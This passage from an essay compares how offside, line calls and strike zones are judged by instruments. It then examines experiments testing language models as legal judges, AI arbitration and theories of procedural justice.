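Collins thinks that even better sensors would not solve the problem with offside. Officials turn continuous events into verdicts, and in some cases the verdict depends on a fact that is either true or false. In cricket, a ball either brushed the bat on its way to the catcher or did not. A thin edge is harder to detect than a thick one but is equally out, so any instrument that makes the contact easier to detect is welcome. In offside, the advantage depends on the distance. A player two metres behind the defence has a real advantage, while a player one millimetre behind it has none except the one the rule defines. Collins compares a millimetre offside to a sliver clipped from a gold bar and given the same stamp as a full tenth of the bar.

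On this view, the aim of officiating is justice, not exactness. A decision is sufficiently just if viewers do not feel they could easily have made a better one, and the official's call should stand unless a quick replay shows it to be obviously wrong. For offside, Collins proposes that "only if a player looks offside is the player offside". The attacker would get the benefit of any doubt, much as a criminal court requires proof beyond reasonable doubt.

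Collins also complains that the league hid the margin of error by drawing its offside lines one pixel thick, and he calls the result a "show trial". In earlier work he had warned that such displays create a false transparency, since people believe they can see how the decision was reached when the most important part is missing. Cricket's edge detectors do better because they show the sound trace beside the pictures, so viewers can judge whether a spike came from the bat or from an elbow brushing a pad. The complaint about concealment is the stronger of the two, but it does not support the "looks offside" test, because a league could meet it by publishing the error without changing the law of offside.

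A statistician whom Collins consulted objected that any yes-or-no decision about a distance needs a cut-off, and that judging by the naked eye only adds noise. Collins replies that people need not measure something just because they can. Most people would be outraged by a fine for driving at 51 in a 50 mph zone. The comparison is not entirely convincing, because a driver who is let off for speeding takes nothing from any particular person, whereas a goal allowed because the attacker got the benefit of the doubt counts against the defending team.

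His treatment of goal-line technology is also hard to reconcile with his own theory. He accepts that goal or no goal is a natural yes-or-no matter, like the edge in cricket. Yet he thinks it unjust that Liverpool were denied a goal against Manchester City in January 2019 because the technology measured the ball as 11.2 millimetres short of fully crossing the line. If distance beyond the line has no value of its own, a ball a centimetre short is not a goal. His remaining objection is that the measurement may be inaccurate. The error published for that incident was an average of 3.6 millimetres, which does not show how large the worst errors are.

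Zglinski replies that "looks offside" would turn a rule into a standard. Officials now decide only whether the attacker was ahead. Under the proposal they would also have to judge whether the gap was visible enough, and football's experience with handball and fouls suggests that this would produce more disputes. He adds that decisions became less accurate and less predictable in leagues that tried removing the calibrated lines from the VAR's pictures.

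The loss of accuracy should not worry Collins much, since accuracy here presumably means agreement with the exact line he wants to give up. The loss of predictability is harder for him to dismiss, because if justice has to be seen to be done, it matters that people looking at the same picture expect the same verdict.

Zglinski proposes keeping the rule and showing the uncertainty by drawing the line 10 to 15 cm thick and disallowing a goal only when the attacker is beyond it. The Dutch league was testing this when he wrote. He also suggests counting only the feet, because players run with their feet. Collins had already objected that any new margin moves the dispute to a new place, and with a 15 cm line, someone will still be offside by 15.1 cm. But the margin also changes which mistakes officials make. In the invented example, a goal disallowed for a measured offside of 2.4 cm has a 29%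 chance of being valid, compared with about 1% for a goal disallowed just past 10 cm. With the margin, however, some attackers who were offside will score.

### Ignoring the error, tolerating it, or trusting the official

Most competitions treat the measured position as exact. According to the BBC's *Why VAR offside images are not always what they seem*, every competition except the Premier League judged offside to the millimetre in November 2025.

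The Premier League allows a tolerance of 5 cm. It introduced thicker lines in the 2021/22 season. According to Crystal Palace's *Video Assistant Referee procedure*, the head of the league's referees' body said that this restored the benefit of the doubt to the attacker and would have allowed 20 of the goals disallowed the previous season. Wirtz's goal also stood because of the tolerance, though officials in Germany, Italy or Spain would have disallowed it. But the league does not explain the tolerance in its pictures, so viewers see a toe across the line and then hear that the goal stands. The BBC calls the tolerance "little known". English football has adopted something like Zglinski's margin, but without the openness that was half the reason for it.

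Cricket uses a third method. A batter can be out "leg before wicket" if the ball hits the leg and would otherwise have hit the stumps. When a team asks for a review, ball-tracking software predicts the path the ball would have taken. The batter is out if at least half of the ball would have hit the stumps, and not out if it would have missed them. If less than half of the ball would have hit them, the on-field umpire's decision stands, which is known as "umpire's call". The same half-ball test applies to whether the ball struck the leg in line with the stumps. A cricket ball is about 7.2 cm across, so the band in which the umpire's decision stands is about 3.6 cm wide.

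The table applies each method to offside, with a band of 5 cm on either side of the line for the third.

| Measured position | Official's call | Error ignored | 5 cm tolerance for the attacker | Official's call stands within 5 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 cm offside | Onside | Offside | Offside | Offside |
| 3 cm offside | Onside | Offside | Onside | Onside |
| 3 cm offside | Offside | Offside | Onside | Offside |
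| 3 cm onside | Offside | Onside | Onside | Offside |

Umpire's call is a form of deferential review, limited to cases in which the machine might be wrong. It comes close to what Collins wants, and he believes that the estimates of tracking error he published with a colleague influenced how cricket uses the technology. Its weakness is that the same measurement can produce opposite verdicts, as the two middle rows show, whereas a tolerance band treats equal measurements equally. Under umpire's call, a bowler can deliver two identical balls and get a wicket for only one of them. The method would be easier to defend if officials were reliable at such small distances, but before VAR they often got offside wrong, and presumably did worst on the closest calls. Within 5 cm, deferring to the flag may be little better than chance.

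### A strike zone for cameras

Baseball had a different problem: its rule was precise enough for an umpire but awkward for a camera, so the league wrote a second version. A pitch that the batter does not swing at is a strike if any part of the ball passes through the strike zone. The rulebook defines the zone as the three-dimensional space above home plate, from the hollow below the batter's kneecap to the midpoint between the shoulders and the top of the trousers, as the batter stands ready to swing. To apply this definition, software would have to find a kneecap under loose cloth and decide when a moving batter was ready.

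Major League Baseball defines a simpler shape for the challenge system it introduced in 2026. The zone is a flat upright rectangle above the middle of the plate. It is 17 inches wide, the same as the plate, and extends from 27% to 53.5% of the batter's standing height. For a batter six feet tall, that is from 19.4 to 38.5 inches above the ground. The league measures each player in advance, so during a game the system needs only the batter's identity and the point where the ball crossed the plane of the rectangle.

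This removes much of the uncertainty by changing what counts as a strike. A batter who crouches gets a smaller zone under the rulebook but not under the machine's definition. A curveball can drop through the front of the rulebook's solid zone and be too low by the middle of the plate, where the machine measures it, so a strike under the rulebook can be a ball under the machine's definition. Since umpires still make the first call, one who applies the rulebook perfectly can lose a challenge. The percentages could also have been different. No measurement of batters' knees would yield exactly 27% for every player, and moving the upper limit by one percentage point shifts the top of a six-foot batter's zone by about 0.7 inches. But the league itself chose and announced the figures, which is better than leaving them to the engineers who set up the cameras.

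### The touch that put Croatia out

Complaints that officiating is now too accurate were loudest after officials disallowed Gvardiol's equaliser for Croatia against Portugal in the round of 32 on 2 July 2026. Portugal had gone 2–1 up deep in stoppage time. In about the 103rd minute, a cross reached Mario Pašalić, who nudged the ball on to Gvardiol. Church explains the decision in *How the new World Cup ball helped knock Croatia out*. Pašalić was well onside when the cross was struck, but on its way to him the ball brushed the head of his teammate Igor Matanović, or perhaps only the tips of his hair. Offside is judged again each time a teammate touches the ball, and by then Pašalić had moved into an offside position. The ball had also come off a Portuguese defender, but that did not help Croatia because the defender had not played it deliberately.

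According to Robson's *What to know about new rules and technology* (2026), nobody could see Matanović's touch with the naked eye or on video. The referee, Espen Eskås, went to the monitor, where a graph of the sensor's readings showed a slight spike as the ball passed Matanović's head. FIFA announced that the data had "proven" contact (Bernama, 2026). Croatia's coach, Zlatko Dalić, said that such decisions kill the emotion of the game. Big Technology's *Automation Makes The World Cup Worse* quotes the writer Roger Pielke Jr., who called the decision "technically correct" and bad for football.

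The case fits the theory of too much accuracy less well than it seems to. The sensor detected a touch, which is the kind of yes-or-no fact for which Collins welcomes instruments. FIFA showed the trace to viewers, much as cricket broadcasters do. A 5 cm tolerance would not necessarily have allowed the goal to stand, because the argument was about whether Matanović had touched the ball, not how far ahead Pašalić stood.

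Some of the doubt concerns the sensor itself, because software or a person has to decide how large a spike must be to count as a touch. Nine days later, Norway's players insisted that the ball had hit an overhead camera cable before England equalised in their quarter-final. FIFA answered that the trace showed no spike, so there was no evidence of contact. FIFA's conclusions in both cases may well be right, but neither can be called proven without knowing how often the sensor registers false touches and how often it misses real ones. FIFA's statement on the Croatia goal gave neither rate.

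If the reading was correct, the remaining objection is to the law. Offside exists to stop attackers waiting behind the defence. Pašalić had timed his run properly and gained nothing from a touch too light to alter the ball's flight. The law was over-inclusive in this way long before the sensor, but nobody noticed because nobody could detect such touches. IFAB could change the law so that a touch counts only if it alters the ball's path. It would then have to say by how much, or leave referees to judge.

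A law that disregarded every touch too faint to see would have given Croatia its equaliser, but it would also have ruled out a goal by Sweden's Mattias Svanberg against Tunisia earlier in the tournament. Officials first disallowed that goal because they believed he had received a free kick directly while offside. COMSOL's *Tracking Performance in the Beautiful Game* describes how the sensor then detected a touch by the tip of Alexander Isak's toe after the free kick, which made Svanberg onside and restored the goal. The cameras could hardly have confirmed that touch either.

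## Language models as judges of legal rules

A sensor can show that a toe touched the ball, but someone must still apply the offside law to that fact. In most legal disputes there is no sensor, and whoever decides the case works from written accounts of what happened, written arguments, earlier rulings and the wording of the law. A large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict how a passage continues, can take all of this as input and produce a verdict with reasons.

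Researchers test a model as a judge by giving it a packet of documents and asking for a decision. Norton and Rapoport, a US bankruptcy judge and a law professor, describe a well-known experiment in which the packet held the facts, the briefs, and summaries of the lower court's opinion and the statute. The model had to affirm or reverse the lower court's decision. Researchers have compared models' decisions with the answer they consider legally correct, with the decisions of human judges who read the same packet, and with a real court's judgment. A model can do well on one comparison and badly on another. Where judges often depart from the law, for example, no model can match both the judges and the law.

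### A war-crimes appeal

Spamann and Kloehn (2016), in *Justice is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, Than We Thought*, first ran the experiment on human judges. They had 32 US federal judges spend 55 minutes on a real appeal from an international war-crimes tribunal, with fictitious briefs about one easily understood point of law. Each judge saw one of four versions of the case, which varied whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent and whether the defendant came across as sympathetic or unsympathetic. Sympathy influenced the judges, although the defendant's character had no bearing on the legal question. Precedent had little visible effect, and law professors who tried to predict the outcome had expected it to matter more.

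In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave the same appeal to OpenAI's GPT-4o. Precedent strongly affected its decisions, but sympathy did not. Law students who had earlier taken the same test behaved similarly. Tech.co's *Study* reports that GPT-4o followed precedent over 90% of the time and the students 85%. It also reports that sympathy swayed the judges 65% of the time, but the experiment cannot show this, because each judge saw only one version of the case and nobody knows how they would have decided another.

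The results for the judges are imprecise because the sample was small. Posner and Saran count 31 judges, so each half of the experiment had about 15. If roughly half of each group affirmed, the difference between the groups would have a margin of error of about 35 percentage points. The experiment could therefore detect only a very large effect of sympathy, and it could easily have missed a moderate effect of precedent. The finding that judges ignore precedent is much less secure than the finding that GPT-4o follows it, because researchers can run a model as often as they like.

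A formalist judge follows rules and precedents and disregards everything else. Posner and Saran (2025) tried to make GPT-4o less formalist by asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule, and by explicitly telling it to consider sympathy. The verdicts hardly changed. GPT-4o sometimes mentioned the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant. This account comes from *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, a summary that Anthropic's Claude drafted and Posner and Saran lightly edited. The summary suggests that the tendency lies deep in the model's architecture, but a few failed prompts cannot establish that. The cause might just as well be the training, which differs between models.

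### Which state's law governs a crash

When a road accident involves more than one US state, a court first has to choose which state's law applies. Wyoming uses a rule, which selects the law of the state where the accident happened. South Dakota uses a standard, which favours the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. If two Nebraskans collide in Kansas, Wyoming's rule selects Kansas law, while South Dakota's standard, as the researchers understood it, selects Nebraska law because both drivers live there.

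Klerman and Spamann (2022, *Law Matters*) gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide a case of this kind, varying the doctrine, the place of the accident and which party seemed more sympathetic. They found no evidence that sympathy made a difference, and at best weak evidence that the law did or that the rule constrained judges more than the standard did. According to a summary of the study in Lutzi (2023, *Law Matters*), judges who were supposed to apply the standard tended to go by the place of the accident anyway, and there was some bias towards plaintiffs under both doctrines.

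Posner and Saran repeated this experiment with GPT-5 in a follow-up called "Silicon Formalism". Computertrends' *AI jako soudce* gives the share of decisions that followed the law:

| Decider | Followed the law |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| 61 federal judges | 52% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |

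*OpenAI GPT-5 surpasse les juges fédéraux dans une expérience de raisonnement juridique* points out that the judges did about as well as a coin toss. They could have got that score without guessing. When the rule and the standard point to different states, a judge who always chose the state where the accident happened would be right every time under Wyoming's rule and wrong every time under South Dakota's standard, scoring 50% overall. Lutzi's summary suggests that some judges did roughly this. Others were probably confused by an unfamiliar problem.

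The low scores for GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout show that not every language model follows the law perfectly. They are also some evidence against the suspicion that GPT-5 had merely memorised the answer. Klerman and Spamann published their study in 2022, so the case may have been in GPT-5's training data, but it may also have been in the training data of the models that scored 50%.

GPT-5 made no errors under either doctrine, so its score was the same whether the law took the form of a rule or a standard. On Kaplow's comparison of costs, this seems to weaken the case for rules. But the experimenters had picked a case in which, on their reading, the standard has one right answer, because they needed one to score responses. Hart would place such a case in the standard's core. If the drivers came from different states and had met in a third, there might be no agreed answer, and a perfect score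 would be meaningless. The experiment shows that GPT-5 could apply a standard where its result was clear, but vagueness causes problems in the cases where the result is unclear.

### Better at law or worse at judging

On one reading of these results, the models are better than judges at a judge's main job, which is applying the law. People arrange their affairs around what the law says, and drivers and insurers cannot plan if a court's choice of governing law is about as accurate as a random guess. A party also should not lose because the judge finds the other side more likeable.

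Posner and Saran lean towards a different reading, and Norton and Rapoport quote them calling the judges' apparent weakness "actually a strength". Judges can depart from a rule when following it would produce a bad outcome. Part of their case is an argument from resemblance:

1. GPT-4o decided the war-crimes appeal almost exactly as law students did.
2. Experienced judges are better at judging than law students.
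3. Therefore GPT-4o is a worse judge than experienced judges.

The conclusion does not follow from these premises alone. Experienced judges may be better than students at assessing witnesses, running a trial or spotting a bad argument, but no better, or even worse, at ignoring a defendant's charm. The argument also requires evidence that sensitivity to sympathy is part of what makes experienced judges better. The experiment does not provide it, because it compared how people decided but did not assess which decisions were good.

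A judge's reason for departing from a rule also matters. In Fuller's example of the memorial truck, the rule's purpose gives the judge a reason to depart from its wording. A likeable defendant in a war-crimes appeal gives no such reason, at least if the appeal depends on a point of law unrelated to character. A judge could ignore sympathy and still consider purpose, and language models seem to do so to some extent. One test described in *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* uses a ban on shoes in an apartment, introduced to keep the floor clean. A visitor in brand-new shoes violates the rule's wording but not its purpose, while a barefoot visitor with filthy feet does the reverse. In earlier research, language models' verdicts on problems like this correlated very highly with people's. GPT-4o's formalism in the appeal is therefore not the same as reading rules literally.

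The crash experiment gives the wise-judge reading even less support. Sympathy had no detectable effect there, and a judge who applies the place-of-accident rule in a state that has replaced it has probably made a mistake. Posner and Saran caution that a standard leaves judges some discretion, so an apparent error may be a deliberate attempt to avoid an unjust result. The bias towards plaintiffs might come from such attempts. But Posner accepted that some of the judges had got the facts or the law wrong, in a lecture reported in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*

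Both experiments also let judges respond only by deciding the case. Judge Norton told Rapoport that when the law compels a bad result she will "hold my nose and do it", but she first warns the lawyers that they may regret the ruling and suggests they settle. If she has to rule, she might do so orally instead of writing an opinion that others could cite, add a footnote saying why she dislikes the result, or urge the higher court to reconsider. A judge with these habits could follow the law as strictly as GPT-5 and still soften its effects, but an experiment that records only "affirm" or "reverse" would give both the same score.

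Posner attributes the models' formalism to their learning from the "official story" of law, the reasoning in published opinions, which mostly leaves out the pressures and motives behind those opinions. He also doubts that the reasons a model states are the ones that produced its verdict. He accepts that models are good at recognising recurring patterns of fact, but for a case that could go either way, he would rather have a human flip the coin, "so we can argue about it".

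### Criminal cases from eighteen countries

In *JusticeAxis*, Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested several models newer than GPT-4o and GPT-5 on a wider range of law. They collected 256 concluded criminal cases from 18 countries and used 128 of them in the test. For each case, the model received the evidence, including recordings and images, along with background, candidate statutes and comparable precedents. The researchers changed the participants' names and withheld the charge and the outcome. The model had to supply the charge, the disposition, the sentence and its reasons.

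Law professors and practising lawyers had prepared three judgments for every case. One was the court's actual judgment, another applied the matching statute regardless of the circumstances, and the third argued from the story without proper legal support. The researchers then checked which judgment each model's outcome was closest to. The table gives the number of cases, calculated from the researchers' percentages.

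| Model | Court's judgment | Statute applied rigidly | Unsupported grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 120 | 7 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 116 | 7 | 5 |
| Grok 4.6 | 115 | 10 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 108 | 15 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 85 | 15 | 28 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 70 | 19 | 39 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 44 | 26 | 58 |

The four top commercial models together disagreed with the court 53 times, and 39 of those errors were towards applying the statute rigidly. The three open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, erred more often in the opposite direction. The commercial models therefore still show a formalist tilt, but only in a small minority of their verdicts. GPT-5.6 made only eight errors, too few to measure its tilt precisely.

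These results can be reconciled with the war-crimes experiment. Sentencing law usually requires the judge to consider the offender's circumstances, so a model that follows the law will take them into account. In the war-crimes appeal, following the law meant leaving them out. The model may have correctly treated the person's situation as irrelevant there, rather than being unable to weigh it.

The test has three weaknesses. The comparison uses only the disposition and the length of the sentence, so a verdict can be placed in the "unsupported grounds" column even if its reasoning was sound. It also treats the court's judgment as correct, so a model that imposed the same sentence as an overly harsh court was counted as successful. And since recordings of all these cases were public, a model might have recognised a famous one despite the changed names.

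Tu and colleagues also built a system around Qwen3.8-27B in which separate agents establish each element of the offence before another agent decides. It came closest to the court's judgment in 85% of cases, up from 55% for the model alone. The system includes a library of notes on how courts have treated comparable circumstances, and removing the notes shifted its errors towards the statute's default outcome. How formalist an automated judge is therefore depends partly on the material its designers give it.

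### Asking a model what a word means

Some judges have used language models to help interpret the wording of legal texts, a narrower task than deciding a case. Many US judges follow textualism, the view that courts should give a legal text the meaning it would ordinarily have had for reasonable readers when it was enacted. These judges consult dictionaries, which still leave them a good deal of choice. *Against AI Jurisprudence* (Pruss and Allen, 2025) describes the case of a Florida judge who struck down the federal mask mandate on public transport in 2022. The judge found two senses of "sanitation", cleaning things and keeping them clean, and chose the first as the more common, which excluded masks. Researchers who did their own analysis reached the opposite conclusion.

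In Snell v. United Specialty Insurance (2024), Judge Kevin Newsom of a federal appeals court considered a dispute over whether installing an in-ground trampoline was "landscaping". Dictionaries offered no single test. Requiring landscaping to be natural would exclude walkways and accent lights, and requiring it to be decorative would exclude regrading a yard to keep water out of the basement, which Newsom had once done and considered landscaping. Newsom then turned to chatbots, as Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman describe in *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help*. The chatbots' answers could not have changed the result, because other features of the case settled it. But Newsom wrote a separate opinion proposing that judges consider language models as one tool among several, because the models learn from everyday language, take account of context and are easy for anyone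 to use. Newsom also warned that models invent things, miss speech that never reaches the internet, and might be open to manipulation by litigants. In United States v. Deleon, later that year, Newsom asked several models about "physically restrained", collected multiple answers from them and looked for what the answers had in common.

Some evidence supports the idea. Pruss and Allen describe two methods that researchers tested on the rule banning vehicles from the park. In one, researchers asked a model what percentage of the public would call a given object a vehicle. In the other, they measured how close the model's numerical representation of "vehicle" was to that of "bicycle" or "stroller". The results of both methods correlated significantly with those of a survey of 2,800 English speakers.

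Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein, in *Generative Misinterpretation*, argue that this use of models has to overcome two separate problems. One, which they call the reliability gap, is that the same method may not give the same answer when repeated. They reworked supporters' examples and found that small changes to the model, its settings or its input could change the output dramatically, often by enough to alter the outcome of a case. They compare a single chatbot query to a consumer survey with one respondent and an interviewer who makes up the questions on the spot. Nielsen and colleagues likewise found the Snell result brittle, and blame the chat window in particular, because it shows one answer and hides how much the answers vary.

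Their other problem is the epistemic gap, meaning that even a perfectly stable method may measure the wrong thing. To see how the two gaps differ, suppose a model classes the trampoline as landscaping in 70% of its answers to one question. A judge who asks once has a 30% chance of getting the less common answer, while asking a thousand times would pin down the 70% to within about three points. That reduces the randomness but not the effect of wording, since a slightly different question might yield 40%. Neither figure measures the share of English speakers who would call the trampoline landscaping. The vehicle survey narrows this gap for one word, but judges seek help with words that nobody has surveyed.

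Pruss and Allen object to using language models to apply legal terms, even if the models could reproduce public opinion accurately. They hold that applying a legal term always involves a judgment about what the law ought to cover, and that polling people, real or simulated, does not make that judgment democratic. For example, if a council bans vehicles from a park and 40% of people would call a bicycle a vehicle, that percentage does not settle whether the ban applies to bicycles. A judge would need a threshold, and ordinary usage does not supply one. The objection is weaker where nearly everyone agrees, but a judge would have little need for a model in those cases.

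The brittleness that critics found is compatible with GPT-5's perfect consistency because the cases differed. GPT-5 was consistent about a crash to which the experimenters believed the law gave a clear answer, while "landscaping" lies in Hart's penumbra, where a small change can alter the result. Nielsen and colleagues suspect that judges will consult models mostly in hard cases, when the usual sources don't settle the question. If so, models would be least consistent in the cases where judges use them most.

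The choice of model can matter more than the wording of the question. A study described in Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* collected 158,388 answers from five leading systems on whether a party should break a contract when a better deal comes along and it can fully compensate the other side. In the basic version of the question, GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract every time, while Claude Opus 4.1 did so only 3.9% of the time. The systems were giving advice to a party rather than ruling on a case, and reasonable lawyers have long disagreed about the point. But a court that adopted one of these systems for similar questions would also be taking a side in that disagreement, probably without knowing it.

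A few judges have begun to set limits on how courts use language models. When a dissenting judge in Washington, D.C. included ChatGPT's output in a 2025 opinion, Judge Howard wrote separately to raise concerns about security, privacy, reliability and bias. Howard has since co-written a paper proposing a way to identify which parts of a court's work could use these models without violating due process, as Legal Theory Blog's *Smith, Howard & Edezhath on Charting the Gulf Between Artificial Intelligence and Judging* (2026) reports.

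### The AI arbitrator

Outside the courts, a language model already drafts decisions in real disputes. In arbitration, the parties agree to let a private decider settle their dispute and to accept the result. The American Arbitration Association, a leading provider, opened its AI arbitrator to customers in November 2025. According to *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025), it handles only construction disputes between two parties that an arbitrator can decide from written documents. Both parties have to choose it; otherwise, a human arbitrator handles the case as usual.

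American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* sets out the procedure:

1. The parties submit their claims and evidence.
2. The system summarises the submissions, and the parties check that the summaries are accurate.
3. The system analyses the evidence, applies the law and drafts a proposed award that cites the record.
4. A human arbitrator trained by the association reviews the draft, revises it where necessary and issues the award.

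The parties check the summary before the system applies the law. A builder can object that the summary leaves out a delay notice, which keeps the factual error from affecting later steps. But the builder cannot object through this check that the system misjudged what the notice meant under the contract. The assessor's form that recorded no foot problems for an amputee would have passed such a check, because the entry was accurate. The human arbitrator has to catch mistakes of classification. Bridget McCormack, the association's president, accepts this and describes every award as the human arbitrator's own.

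According to Troutman Pepper Locke's *The AI Arbitrator*, the association trained the system on its past awards in documents-only construction cases and refined it with examples that experts had labelled. This makes sense for similar disputes, but it gives old awards an influence they did not have before. An arbitrator's award ordinarily settles one dispute and does not bind the next arbitrator. A model trained on thousands of awards carries their patterns, including any mistaken ones, into every new draft.

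McCormack reports that early testing showed cases finishing 20–25% faster and costing at least 35% less. The figures come from the association itself and cover only construction disputes decided on documents, which were presumably among the cheaper ones already. They do not show how often the human arbitrator changes a draft, which would better indicate how much the review adds. There is still little evidence from actual use. Trend Hunter's *American Arbitration Association AI Arbitrator Is Now Available* (2026) reported in March that the system had processed its first official case.

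## Procedural justice: what a fair process requires

Procedural justice is the fairness of the process that leads to a decision, as distinct from the fairness of the outcome. A builder who loses before the American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator may be glad that the case ended sooner and cost less, but neither fact shows that the process was fair. Philosophers and lawyers ask what a process must include to be fair, while psychologists ask what leads people to believe that it is. The difference matters for automation because an institution can make a process look fairer without changing how it works.

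### Cake, trials and gambling

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls distinguished perfect, imperfect and pure procedural justice. They differ in whether the right outcome can be defined independently of the procedure, and in whether the procedure is certain to produce it.

Rawls's example of perfect procedural justice is dividing a cake. If equal shares are fair, the person who cuts the cake should take the last slice, because someone who wants as much cake as possible will then cut equal slices. A criminal trial is an example of imperfect procedural justice. The right outcome is to convict the defendant only if he committed the offence, but a trial conducted without error may still convict an innocent person. Gambling is an example of pure procedural justice, in which there is no standard for a fair outcome apart from the procedure itself. If people freely make a series of fair bets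 and nobody cheats, the final distribution of money is fair whatever it is. Rawls added that people must actually make the bets, since a distribution is not fair merely because fair bets could have produced it.

A line call is a case of imperfect procedural justice because the ball was either in or out regardless of the call, and no instrument is certain to get it right. Better sensors bring line calls closer to perfect procedural justice. The coin toss before a football match is a clear example of pure procedural justice, since no team can complain that it deserved to win the toss.

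Fouls are harder to classify. A referee who waves play on after an obviously reckless tackle is wrong, just as Hart's scorer can be wrong. But in a borderline case, no further fact would settle whether the challenge was careless. Rawls's category of "quasi-pure" procedural justice fits these cases better than pure procedural justice, under which a coin toss would serve as well as a referee. He thought that justice often leaves open a range of acceptable laws, and that whichever of them a just legislature enacts is just. Similarly, when both a penalty and no penalty are defensible, the decision that counts is the one the referee reached after honestly considering the challenge. Accuracy cannot justify having a machine decide such a case, because there is no correct answer for it to match. The justification has to come from who authorised the machine and how it reached its verdict.

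A trial involves both kinds of decision. Whether the defendant fired the gun is a question of fact, like a line call, while choosing a sentence within the range the statute allows is more like calling a borderline foul.

Rawls's categories do not settle what a fair trial must include. Suppose two courts convict innocent people equally often, but only one lets defendants speak. Most people would call that court fairer, for reasons other than its error rate.

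### Control, voice and reasoned argument

In *Procedural Justice* (1975), the psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker distinguished control over the decision from control over the process, that is, over which evidence and arguments the decider hears. In their experiments, people generally preferred procedures that let each side present its own case over those in which an investigator gathered the evidence. They argued that people prefer this because they still want to influence a decision they have handed to someone else, and can do so by presenting the evidence.

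Three years later they qualified this, arguing that a neutral expert should control both the process and the decision when a dispute is about what is true. If the parties are competing over who gets what, they should present their own cases, because each knows their own circumstances best. On this view, a tennis player loses little by having no say in how the cameras track the ball, but a builder arguing about who should pay for a delay loses much more if someone else chooses the evidence.

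The psychologist Gerald Leventhal (1980) proposed six criteria that people use to judge whether a procedure is fair:

- **Consistency:** the procedure is the same for everyone and stays the same over time.
- **Bias suppression:** deciders have no personal stake and do not let preconceptions guide them.
- **Accuracy:** decisions rest on good information.
- **Correctability:** someone can change a wrong decision.
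- **Representativeness:** the procedure reflects the concerns of the groups it affects.
- **Ethicality:** the procedure avoids means such as deceit or invasion of privacy.

Tom Tyler, another psychologist, asked people in Chicago about their dealings with the police and courts. In his account, people look for a chance to speak, a neutral decider, respectful treatment and signs that the authority's motives are trustworthy. They want to speak only partly to influence the result. Tyler's collaborator Allan Lind and two colleagues tested this in 1990 in an experiment that gave students a work target. Some students could comment before the experimenter set the target, some only afterwards, and some not at all. Those who commented beforehand rated the procedure fairest. Those who commented afterwards could no longer change the target, but they still rated the procedure as fairer than did those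 who never got to comment. People apparently take being allowed to speak as a sign that they count as members of the group.

In *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication* (1978), the legal theorist Lon Fuller argued that adjudication is distinctive because the affected person takes part by presenting proofs and reasoned arguments, and that anything that makes this participation meaningless destroys adjudication. A judge of livestock at a country fair does not adjudicate in Fuller's sense, because listening to the farmers' arguments is not part of the job. Most line calls in sport would not count either, whether a person or a machine makes them.

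The legal theorist Lawrence Solum, in *Procedural Justice* (2004), asked why people should obey a judgment that they believe, or even know, to be wrong. His answer can be set out in steps:

1. Every workable procedure sometimes reaches the wrong verdict.
2. A legal system needs the people it has wrongly judged to treat the verdict as binding anyway.
3. The procedure's general accuracy does not give them enough reason to do so.
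4. A reasonable opportunity to take part, through notice and a hearing, helps to supply that reason.
5. Therefore a procedure that binds people should normally give them such an opportunity.

The third step is open to challenge. Someone who would have chosen the most accurate procedure in advance has some reason to accept its occasional mistakes. Tennis players seem to accept electronic line calls for roughly this reason. But they chose to enter the tournament, and their representatives can argue with the organisers about the technology between seasons. A person accused of owing a benefit debt has usually chosen neither the agency nor its software, so Solum's argument is stronger in that case.

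### What the machine, the institution and a person can supply

Machines meet the requirement of consistency better than any other. An ordinary program always gives the same answer to the same input, whereas referees treated Boateng's elbow and Hummels's differently. Language models are less consistent, as the varying answers about "landscaping" showed. A model trained on court records may also learn patterns unrelated to the offence. *LLMs on Trial* (2025) examines whether a model would predict a harsher penalty simply because a higher court heard the case. Consistency also depends on the institution, because if it updates the software mid-month, two claimants with identical files may get different verdicts.

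A machine has no financial stake that could bias its decisions, but its owner may have one. A city that keeps the fines from its speed cameras has a financial interest in where they are placed and how they are set. Hidden prejudice is easier to test for in a machine than in a person. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) cites the economist Sendhil Mullainathan's point that nobody can reliably test a human judge by presenting a case again with only the defendant's race changed. Anyone with access to a program can run that test thousands of times, but only the institution can grant that access.

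A machine's accuracy depends on the task, and is higher for offside positions than for fouls. Whether its mistakes can be corrected depends mostly on the institution. Rerunning the same program on the same wrong data will repeat the mistake, so someone must be able to introduce other evidence and change the result. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) treats appeal to a human judge as an important safeguard, but allows that AI might manage repetitive small claims through digital forms.

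The institution also has to ensure representativeness, since engineers and officials choose the thresholds long before anyone receives a verdict. A benefits agency could ask claimants' groups what its form leaves out. The institution must also consider who can use the system well. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* warns that parties who understand AI may gain an unfair advantage over those who do not, presumably by knowing, for instance, which phrasing sways a model. Ethicality concerns how the institution gathers its evidence. FIFA scanned professional footballers' bodies before a tournament, but few people would want a benefits office to do the same to claimants.

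On Fuller's account, a party has a voice only if their argument can change the decision on its merits. Unlike a goal-line sensor, a language model can respond to arguments, in the practical sense that different arguments produce different verdicts. GPT-4o, for example, followed the precedents it received in the war-crimes appeal. This responsiveness is worth less if irrelevant changes in wording also alter the verdict. Institutions can strengthen voice by letting people speak at the right stage, as the AI arbitrator does when parties check the summary of their case before the system applies the law.

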